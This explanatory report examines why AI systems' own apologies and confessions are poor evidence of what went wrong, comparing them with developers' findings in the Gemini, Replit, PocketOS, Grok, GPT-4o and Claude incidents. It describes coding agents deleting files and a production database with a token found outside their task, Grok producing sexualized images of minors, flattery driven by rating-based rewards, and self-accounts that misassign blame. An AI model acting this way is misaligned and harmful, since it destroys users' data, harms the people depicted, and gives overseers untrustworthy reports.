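A model's emotional words are better evidence of why it acted when it writes them before acting. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure* describes a screenshot from June 2025 in which Gemini wrote, "I have made so many mistakes that I can no longer be trusted." It then deleted the code files it had created. TechRadar quotes what seems to be the same message, in which Gemini also recommended finding "a more competent assistant". These sentences were in the context window when Gemini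 wrote the delete command, so they could have influenced it. A tester could check this without access to the model's activations by removing the self-criticism and seeing whether Gemini still deleted the files. Replit's agent wrote "panicked" only after it had deleted the database, so the word could not have affected the command.

### Does a confession make things worse?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks users should avoid pressing an agent to confess. Responding to the Replit case in *Do not yell at the language model*, he argued that a model's earlier messages strongly influence its next ones. If it has called you "bro", it will probably do so again. Similarly, a visible mistake moves the model from the character of a competent assistant toward that of an incompetent one. A groveling apology adds more text in the incompetent character's voice, so he expects more mistakes to follow.

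He offers no measurements, but some evidence supports part of his argument, that emotional text in the context window tends to produce more emotional text. In another test, Soligo and colleagues cut off extremely distressed responses shortly before the end and had models continue them. Even the Gemma model they had trained to stay calm continued with high distress in 38% of cases, and no model they tested recovered consistently. The Anthropic study also found that an earlier phrase about a marriage going well or badly affected how Claude processed an identical sentence about an anniversary party.

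Soligo and colleagues measured how distressed the continuations sounded, not whether the models made more errors in later work, so their results don't show that emotional language leads to mistakes. The finding that desperation increases cheating makes this link more plausible, but the researchers produced that desperation by changing activations, and a user's demand for an apology may not have the same effect.

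Goedecke also doesn't separate the effect of the confession from the effect of the mistake. The failed command stays in the context window whether or not the agent apologizes, so the mistake may have done the harm he describes before any confession. His claim is a reasonable guess until someone tests it. A tester could start from the same mistake many times, ask for a confession in half of the runs and make a neutral correction in the rest, then give the agent the same next task and count its errors.

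His practical advice is sound even if the guess is wrong, because it takes little effort to follow. He suggests correcting the model matter-of-factly, starting a new conversation if little context would be lost, or going back to the message before the mistake and rewriting it. But a user who has lost data should save the transcript first, since it may contain the exact command the agent ran. Going back in the conversation also may not restore lost files.

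His advice also shouldn't stop anyone from asking what happened. To recover the files, a user needs to know which ones the agent deleted and with what command, and Claude had volunteered most of these facts before Baude wrote anything. A user who writes "Admit that you were careless" is asking only for a judgment, and the agent will probably agree with it.

### What an apology changes

Within a conversation, an apology may make the agent more cautious or, if Goedecke is right, less competent, and the user can't tell in advance which. Like a promise, it has no effect on a new conversation unless the product saves it. Shane points out that ChatGPT's promise to tailor its advice to radishes would not help the next person who asked about them, or even Shane herself. Neither the deletion nor the apology changed the parameters of the model Baude was using. One social media user quoted by NDTV wrote,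 probably joking, that Claude "has learned a lesson and he is very sorry", but Baude's next session would start from the same model.

An apology also doesn't show that the agent can repair the damage. Gemini CLI had misread the result of one command, and its attempts to help Gupta relied on the same wrong assumption about where his files were. After reading the transcript, Vanlightly wrote that he wasn't sure he would want such an agent to even attempt a repair, in case it did more damage. He recommends safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation, such as read-only backups and older versions that nothing can overwrite. Baude recovered everything through a similar safeguard, Dropbox's version history, which didn't depend on Claude's apology.

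## What goes wrong when news reports quote a chatbot about itself?

William Baude knew what he had typed just before Claude apologized to him, but someone who reads a chatbot's apology in the news often doesn't know what the user asked for. In the first days of January 2026, many news organizations reported that Grok had apologized for sexualized images of children or had admitted the failures behind them. They generally quoted Grok correctly, but many misdescribed what they were quoting.

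### Four replies

In late December 2025, Grok gained a button for editing images on X. DW reports that there were soon many complaints about people using it to undress women and children in pictures. According to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, one user asked Grok to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", and Grok posted the result. Over the following days, Grok commented on such images in replies to users.

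| When | What the user wanted | What Grok posted |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, December 31 | An apology | "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025" |
| Later, in replies to the apology | "A defiant non-apology" | "xAI is revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities" |
| Thursday, January 1 | To know whether Grok had made such pictures of minors | "There are isolated cases" |
| Friday, January 2 | To raise similar concerns | "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" |

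Techdirt quotes the first user as requesting "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", while The Daily Beast quotes the request as "sincere apology". Either way, the user chose both the kind of text and its tone. Grok's letter began "Dear Community" and ended "Sincerely, Grok". The defiant version opened the same way and ended "Unapologetically, Grok".

The apology did estimate the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and mention a possible violation of US law, but both points may have come from Grok's own earlier replies. The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) describes a user asking Grok to estimate the ages of two girls in such a picture, and then asking about the legal consequences. If the apology came later in the same thread, both points were already in Grok's context window, so they are not evidence that xAI had looked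 into the incident.

The "Meesa so sorry" in that headline comes from yet another version. Techdirt says several users told Grok to rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character. The London Economic reported the result as "a bizarre apology". A reporter who had seen the defiant letter first could have reported by the same method that Grok refused to apologize.

### From "Grok says" to "xAI has acknowledged"

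The headlines drew on different replies. The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) used Wednesday's letter, as did a similar headline in Newsweek. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) relied mainly on the replies from Thursday and Friday, which contained no apology.

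Mike Masnick of Techdirt overlooked this difference when he included Reuters among the outlets that said Grok had apologized. He also wrote that most sites left out the user's request. The Hill and the Daily Beast did mention it, but their headlines gave no hint of it. Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, as Masnick acknowledged.

Mishra and Sriram emailed xAI for comment and received the message "Legacy Media Lies." The Canadian broadcaster CTV, which republished their story, asked xAI whether a spokesperson or an AI had written Grok's statement and received the same message.

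CTV had good reason to ask, because Grok's reply on Friday used the word "we", and xAI had published its own apology for Grok's antisemitic posts on the chatbot's account in July 2025. The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* notes that an NBC News headline attributed that apology to the "AI chatbot Grok", although xAI had written it. The Decoder's headline named xAI. In January, however, Grok was answering individual users, one of whom had told it what tone to use, so the replies were almost certainly the model's own output.

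Other outlets nevertheless presented Grok's statements as the company's. The Daily Beast ran the headline *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Tech Digest wrote that xAI "has acknowledged lapses in safeguards", but reported further down that xAI had answered Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism* attributed the apology to "the people behind" the chatbot.

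This mistake also affected what other people said about the case. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quotes Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, criticizing xAI for calling the cases "isolated". That word came from Grok's reply on Thursday, and the article cites no one at xAI who had used it. It would have been better for Turkheimer to respond to something the company had said or done.

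Grok's reply also gave no number to support "isolated". It included the claim that Grok had "reviewed recent interactions", which readers had no way to check. Researchers at AI Forensics, a nonprofit group, examined 20,000 images that Grok had generated between December 25 and January 1. Fortune (2026) reports that 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger, and that 30 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Readers may disagree about whether that counts as isolated, but they can use these figures to judge.

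### A repair without a repairer

CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue. A reader could easily conclude that xAI had found the fault and assigned people to it, but nobody at the company had confirmed this. Taylor Lorenz notes in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (2026) that Elon Musk was posting advice on January 4 about getting the best images out of Grok. When WIRED looked two days later, Grok was still undressing people in images.

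According to The New York Times (2026), Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Later that month, X announced that nobody would be able to ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

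The first of these restrictions came six days after Grok's reply promising an urgent fix. Engineers may have been working on one by January 2, but the reply is poor evidence of that, because Grok could have generated the same sentence if nobody had started. The later changes don't show that the early reports were right to repeat Grok's claim.

The word "lapses" also suggests an explanation, that xAI had working safeguards and they failed by accident. Parker Molloy, who writes The Present Age, points to evidence that the problem came from xAI's design choices. The company had marketed Grok as less restricted than its competitors and had introduced a "Spicy" mode for suggestive content in 2025. A reporter for The Verge found that this mode produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. This evidence doesn't prove that xAI intended Grok to sexualize children, but it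 gave reporters reason to investigate the claim of "lapses", which many of them instead printed as the cause.

### Who takes the blame

Molloy's main complaint is that such reports hold the product responsible instead of the company. She writes that when a car's brakes fail, nobody publishes the headline "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash." Lorenz similarly argues that if Google did something wrong, reporters wouldn't quote headlines from its search results as the company's official response.

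Some of the January coverage fits their description. CBS wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", although a user had asked for the apology. DW reported that Grok "is searching for solutions", which presents the chatbot as both the cause of the problem and the one in charge of solving it.

In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, an essay for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that this kind of language draws attention away from developers. That is plausible, but none of the three pieces, theirs, Molloy's or Lorenz's, cites a test of whether readers of such headlines blame companies less. Molloy also says that headlines about Grok's apology are exactly what xAI wants, but offers no evidence for this.

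The case against the headlines holds even if that claim is false and even if Masnick is wrong that language models cannot apologize or confess at all. If Grok could apologize sincerely, it would still have no authority to announce xAI's engineering plans. Reporters wouldn't accept such an announcement from a junior employee's social media account without calling the company.

A report can name the chatbot without treating it as responsible. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) came out on the same Friday as Grok's promise. It opens with what Grok generated, the apparent breach of the product's own rules, and the French government's accusation. Reporters could establish all of this without asking Grok.

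### Nothing else to quote?

The technology journalist Casey Newton was more forgiving. In a comment Lorenz quotes, he expressed "some sympathy" for reporters who had asked the company for a response, been brushed off and been left with only Grok's reply.

His point explains why a reporter would want to use the reply, since a story with no response from the accused company looks incomplete. But that doesn't justify leaving out the question that prompted the reply. CTV, in the same position, handled it well by telling readers what it had asked and that xAI hadn't answered.

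Reporters soon also had a real company statement to quote. Fortune quotes a post from X's Safety account saying that the platform's measures against illegal content include removing it and permanently suspending accounts. Unlike what Grok wrote, the part Fortune quotes contains no admission of a lapse or promise of a fix. Lorenz, writing on the day Fortune's article appeared, described the automatic email as the only official response from xAI and didn't mention X's post.

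Molloy thinks xAI's refusal to engage should have led the story. One of her suggested headlines is "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). But according to Lorenz, xAI automatically sends that message to everyone who emails its press address, so it shows how the company treats reporters in general, not that anyone there had read a question about children. The word "responds" gives an automatic message too much meaning, which is close to the error Molloy is criticizing. Her other suggested headline, that Musk's company refuses to comment, is better.

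### When a quotation is sound

Quoting a chatbot about itself makes sense when the story would still be accurate even if everything the chatbot wrote were false. In August 2025, AFP compared several of Grok's explanations for its suspension and reported that they conflicted. Because the story was about the replies themselves, AFP didn't have to decide which was right. But it also wrote that Grok "lashed out" at Musk, which unnecessarily attributed anger to the chatbot.

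A chatbot's words are also good evidence of what it told a user. In July 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old who came to believe, through conversations with ChatGPT, that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He was later hospitalized several times with manic episodes. According to The Present Age, ChatGPT had assured him, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" Because Irwin read that sentence, it matters regardless of what caused the model to write it.

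His mother then asked ChatGPT to "please self-report what went wrong". It wrote a long self-criticism, and the Journal sent subscribers an alert saying that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in a "stunning moment of self reflection". Her wording implied that something had gone wrong, and ChatGPT predictably agreed. ChatGPT could have summarized the earlier conversation correctly if it still had access to it, but the Journal could have done the same.

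As Molloy points out, the article contained better evidence about the cause. OpenAI had already found GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable" and had announced a rollback in April, before Irwin's harmful conversations in May. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for six years, said that AI companies were not prioritizing this problem and were trading it off against releasing new models, and reporters could ask him how he knew.

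Sometimes a chatbot writes a sentence worth quoting on its merits. A writer for Columbia Journalism Review who had asked chatbots to edit an article quoted this line from ChatGPT: "A human source can be held accountable; a chatbot cannot." Readers can judge that argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, but not a chatbot's claim that engineers are repairing a safeguard.

### What newsrooms advise

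In August 2023, the Associated Press added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow (Reuters Institute, 2023). The chapter advises journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems and to remember that these systems are built by people with their own biases and aims (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). An earlier AP entry on ChatGPT explained that such tools have no thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do (PR Newswire, *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, "Woke" and More*, 2023).

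This advice would rule out "Grok apologizes", but perhaps not "Grok says". AP's rules for its own use of AI may be more helpful. Popular Science's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists* reports that AP staff must treat anything an AI system generates as "unvetted source material". Under that rule, a reporter could treat "urgently fixing" as a tip and ask xAI about it, but couldn't publish it as fact until someone confirmed it.

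Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, lists additions to the latest edition, including an entry on AI agents, but no rule specifically for when a chatbot comments on its own conduct. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that journalism organizations had not yet issued consistent guidelines for covering generative AI, and that technology reporters had set their own standards.

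Some advocates would go further than AP. Tech Policy Press describes principles from Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, who wants writers to name the companies behind a technology and never attribute agency to the technology itself. Following this literally could make it hard to write even that Grok posted an image. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji make the more practical suggestion of replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs", which describes what a reporter can observe.

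### How common is the problem?

Researchers have measured how often news reports describe AI in human terms, though with different definitions.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared how often news articles cast AI as a speaker or thinker in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The share of sentences that did so fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, partly because the earlier period included many articles about what AI "thinks" celebrities will look like in old age. Among these sentences, though, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common. The two people who hand-classified samples agreed on only about 60% to 65% of them, so the category's boundaries are rough.

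*AnthroScore* (2024) measures how strongly a sentence's wording suggests a human subject. News headlines scored higher than research paper abstracts, and "say" was among the main verbs in the highest-scoring headlines. A later study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, found that 45.5% of articles focused on language models presented them as agents, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms.

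None of these figures measures how often headlines say a chatbot "admitted", "confessed" or "apologized for" something. Critics' collections of examples don't measure it either, because they leave out the headlines that got it right. They may also count one editorial decision several times. For example, Lorenz quotes a local NBC station's headline that matches The Hill's word for word. Freezenet's *Mainstream Media Publishes More Misleading Headlines About AI* (2026) adds examples from the Los Angeles Times and the security company Malwarebytes, which shows that the practice had spread widely but not what share of coverage it made up.

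### Rewriting a headline

The original Reuters headline is a useful one to repair because its verb was relatively restrained:

> Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of "minors in minimal clothing" on X

Changing "says" to "posts" would not help much, because the headline would still give readers an unconfirmed cause. "Admits" would be worse, since it implies that the statement is true, and the headline would then also present the lapses as fact.

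A better version starts with what reporters had established and then names the company that owed an explanation:

> Musk's Grok made images of minors in minimal clothing; xAI has not explained why

The story could still quote Grok: "In a reply to a user on Friday, the chatbot wrote that 'lapses in safeguards' were being fixed. xAI did not say whether anyone at the company had approved that statement."

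## How do developers' findings compare with the model's own account?

xAI gave reporters no explanation of Grok's images in early January 2026, but six months earlier it had published a fairly detailed account of why the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler. Companies that run a chatbot or host an agent's work can investigate a failure from outside the model. They can rerun the system with one instruction removed, look up what an access key permitted, or compare one server with another. A model that only answers "Why did you do that?" does none of this, so its account and the company's findings often name different causes.

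### The lines behind Grok's July posts

According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), the antisemitic posts began with an update to Grok's code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. The update restored outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

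xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and ran its ablations to find out which instructions were responsible. In the statement that Willison quotes, it named three lines, which told Grok to:

- tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct
- pick up a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply
- answer as a human would, in an engaging way and without repeating the post.

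xAI reported that these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. They also led it to reinforce leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The company blamed the instruction about tone in particular, because Grok followed earlier posts when it should have refused.

Two of these instructions look harmless, so a person who read the prompt would probably have suspected only the one about political correctness. Grok had every line in its context window but was no better able to tell which ones were responsible.

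But the experiments don't support xAI's claim, quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, that the cause was independent of the language model. Removing lines from a prompt can show that those lines affected the model that received them. To show that the model played no part, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to other models, and it reported no such test. On July 12, Elon Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underlying the product. Both statements could be partly right if the old instructions triggered posts that a differently trained model would not have written. In that case, deleting the lines stopped the posts but left the model just as likely to write them if given similar instructions.

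The quoted findings contain no numbers, so readers can't tell how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, or whether one line was enough on its own. On July 8, xAI removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims, but that instruction isn't among the three lines. It may have made no difference, or xAI may not have tested it separately.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental companies. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

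According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It hit a login credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. The request, which Crane says took nine seconds, deleted the volume holding the production database, along with the backups attached to that volume.

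The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his article more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane posted on Sunday that the deleted data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane's article had already spread widely by then, and as a result many readers know only the version in which three months of reservations were gone.

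Crane later said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected. This is consistent with the 30 hours of waiting only if the 30 minutes are counted from their direct contact, because Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of discovering the loss, and Crane's article quotes a reply from Cooper. In the same article, Crane also complains that Cooper had not personally responded in public. Good Morning America places the deletion on Saturday, but Crane's article and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* point to Friday.

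### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted a rule in capital letters against guessing and wrote, "that's exactly what I did". It said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It then quoted a rule against destructive git commands and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane put the words "It Confessed in Writing" under his headline and called the text "the agent on the record".

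The agent could have taken much of this from its session, but not all of it.

| Claim in the confession | What the agent could have used | How it compares with other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the volume and nobody had asked it to | The request it sent and Crane's messages | Crane and Railway agree |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands | The system prompt or project rules | Crane finds the rules consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own settings |
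| It didn't read the documentation or check the volume | The absence of such steps from the session | Nobody has published the full session |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Its earlier reasoning, if still available | Nobody has reported a test |
| The deletion was irreversible | Documentation or general knowledge | Railway recovered the data |

The agent's admission that it guessed could be accurate. Anthropic's default settings for Opus 4.6 retain the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so unless Cursor's software removed it, the agent may have been repeating an assumption it wrote down before the deletion. But its instructions also supplied the word "guess", and an agent with a rule against rushing might have confessed to rushing after the same command. A tester could check this by changing the rule after the deletion, asking the same question and seeing whether the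 confession changes.

The agent claimed to have violated every principle, but the rules it quoted do not fully support that. The rule about git, which tracks versions of code, did not literally cover deleting storage from a cloud provider. The agent applied the rule anyway, writing that deleting a volume was "far worse" than the rule's examples. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it treats what may have been a gap in the instructions as plain disobedience. A user who accepts this explanation has no reason to add a rule that names cloud storage.

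Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* questions how anyone could expect a chatbot that contributed to such a mistake to divide the blame accurately. The confession leaves out everyone else's part, including the token's permissions, the lack of a delay before deletion and the decision to keep a production key on the computer. The agent could have noticed the key, since it had found the file, but it couldn't directly see how Railway's systems worked.

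### What Railway found

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway could also see that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind it offers. The agent had no reason to have this information. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could delete data.

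The agent had also used an older route into Railway's system. Railway waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when a person requested it in the dashboard, so the user could undo the request, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. If the delay had applied in April, Crane could have undone the agent's command, regardless of why the agent sent it.

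The agent blamed itself for not reading Railway's documentation, but reading it might not have prevented the deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains to another customer that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, described in the volumes documentation, applied only to the dashboard. The API documentation warned that the deletion was permanent. An agent that read only the volumes page could have concluded that it had two days to undo a mistake.

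This also makes the PocketOS agent's use of "irreversible" more understandable. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a recovery that Replit's own documentation described. In the PocketOS case, Railway's documentation and one of its employees both described such a deletion as permanent. Neither the agent nor Crane took into account that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. If the agent had told Crane to give up, it would have been wrong, but it would have had better grounds than Replit's agent.

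### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers had spent years asking for limited tokens without getting them. But Abdelwahab says tokens can be limited to a workspace or a project, and project tokens can be limited further to one environment. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

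Abdelwahab's tokens restrict where a program can act, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do there. If Crane's domain token had to work on live services, limiting it to production might not have stopped it from deleting the production volume. He needed a token that could change domains but not delete anything. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

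Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation and argues that a copy stored with the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they still existed. He then mentions the off-site copies without specifying which ones Railway used. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway attributes the PocketOS recovery to "a snapshot". The customer in that thread had deleted data with a command inside the database and hoped for the same recovery. Railway replied that the two cases were very different, so the PocketOS recovery does not guarantee that other customers can get their data back.

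Each side also had reasons to stress the other's mistakes. Crane had contacted lawyers, and he blamed Cursor and Railway at length in his article, though he later told PC Gamer (*Here we go again*) that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". Railway admitted faults in its product, but Abdelwahab spends much of his post promoting the company's other tools for agents. He claims that one of them makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" because it offers only a set of predefined tools. This is an overstatement, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. He also overstates Railway's record when he says its philosophy had always been to make every action undoable, since its API had deleted volumes with no way to undo it.

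The agent said it meant to delete a staging volume but sent the production volume's identifier, and neither account explains why. It may have copied the wrong identifier, or the two environments may have shared a volume. A full session log could probably show the cause.

Abdelwahab writes that the agent had decided deletion was "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". Railway's records could show the agent's request but not its reasoning, so he probably relied on Crane's article, which relied partly on the agent's own account. His explanation therefore doesn't independently confirm the agent's confession.

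Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to investigate that question. Crane says Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering production systems, but he doesn't report whether anyone had switched them on. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its role in the deletion.

### Causes in training

At PocketOS, the agent at least had the command in its transcript, but when a model's training causes a mistake, the transcript may contain no evidence of the cause.

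On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

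OpenAI mainly suspected a change in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Each score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

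A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the frank answer. If both signals count equally, the scores become:

frank answer: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

flattering answer: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

With the new signal added, training favors flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher. These scores change the model's parameters but do not appear in its context window. If a user had asked GPT-4o why it was so flattering, it could have described the flattery, but it could have learned about the new signal only if OpenAI or someone else had told it.

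OpenAI's evidence is weaker than its detailed explanation suggests. Restoring the old version removed the whole update at once, so it can show that the update caused the problem but not which part was responsible. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train a version without them and compare the two, which it doesn't report doing. It calls its conclusion an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

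OpenAI gave a more definite explanation of why it released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. No model could give this part of the explanation without access to OpenAI's internal discussions.

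OpenAI's initial explanation, published on April 29 as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), included few of these details. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI had confidently given one cause at first, but three days later it gave several and was less certain of them, so a developer's early explanation also deserves some caution.

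### Causes in the servers

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers than usual while others noticed nothing. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same server, which helps explain why some people were affected much more than others.

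On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a user who wrote in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or code with an obvious error.

A software update on the same day exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that prepares code to run on a particular kind of chip. The bug affected the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and it sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. The chatbot could therefore have produced a bad sentence even when the model had calculated the probabilities correctly.

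Even perfect introspection would not have found the compiler bug, because the fault came after the model's own calculation. A model might detect that a word in its transcript doesn't match what it was about to write, much as Claude Opus 4.1 did with the word "bread" in Jack Lindsey's experiments. But the mismatch wouldn't show whether the cause was a compiler, a wrong setting or a person who had edited the reply. The routing error would be even harder to detect, since nothing in the conversation identifies the server.

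Anthropic's engineers also struggled to diagnose the problems. The compiler bug came and went depending on what ran before or after it and whether they were using debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Standard tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. They eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the compiler bug and shared it with the engineers who had developed the faulty operation.

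With that program, other people could check the bug themselves. Anthropic also disclosed that it had confirmed the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it added Opus 3 to the list on September 12, five days before it published the postmortem. Because the entries are dated, readers can check the postmortem against what Anthropic said at the time.

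### The accounts side by side

The table compares these cases with Grok's May 2025 remarks about South Africa.

| Case | Cause given by the model | Cause found | Method | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction from xAI | An "unauthorized" change to the prompt | xAI's own inquiry | Grok's replies support the change, but not that it was unauthorized |
| Grok, July 2025 | Satire, or an error by an earlier model | Old instructions that a code update brought back | Ablations | None of the experiments |
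| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent guessed and broke its rules | For the damage: a powerful token and no delay before deletion. For the command: nothing established | Railway's review of the request, the token and its own system | Crane confirms the token's use and the recovery |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | None in OpenAI's report | Probably a combination of training changes | Review of training and tests; return to the old version | None for the part played by each change |
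| Claude, August and September 2025 | None in Anthropic's report | Three infrastructure faults | Reproducing a bug; reversing changes | User reports fit the symptoms, and outside engineers received the test program |

The model's account was most useful in May 2025. xAI had put the cause in Grok's prompt, and Grok named it more than a day before the company did.

### How far to trust the developer

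A developer usually has better evidence than its model, but it also chooses what to publish. xAI's May 2025 statement, for example, left out the wording of the instruction and who wrote it. Outsiders could see from Grok's replies that something had changed, but they could not verify xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorized", because that depends on xAI's internal rules and on who had approved what.

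Calling the May change "unauthorized" matters to xAI because it makes an individual responsible for the instruction, when readers might otherwise suspect that the company's leadership wanted it. xAI had given a similar explanation in February. If both explanations are true, the company failed twice in three months to stop one person from changing what a public chatbot told its users. The public evidence doesn't rule out that someone senior approved the change in May.

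Some of the evidence also disappeared. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the relevant replies within hours of the May incident, and xAI removed offensive posts again in July. Removing such posts can be justified, but outsiders then have to rely on screenshots. xAI could have kept copies for researchers.

An admission that makes a company look bad is generally more credible than one that flatters it. OpenAI revealed that it had overruled its testers' doubts, and Anthropic revealed that its tests had missed faults its users noticed. Both companies gained little by doing so. But admitting a small failure can help a company deny a bigger one. In its postmortem, Anthropic says that it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand or server load. The three faults it found explain much of what users saw, but they don't prove that claim, and readers can't check it.

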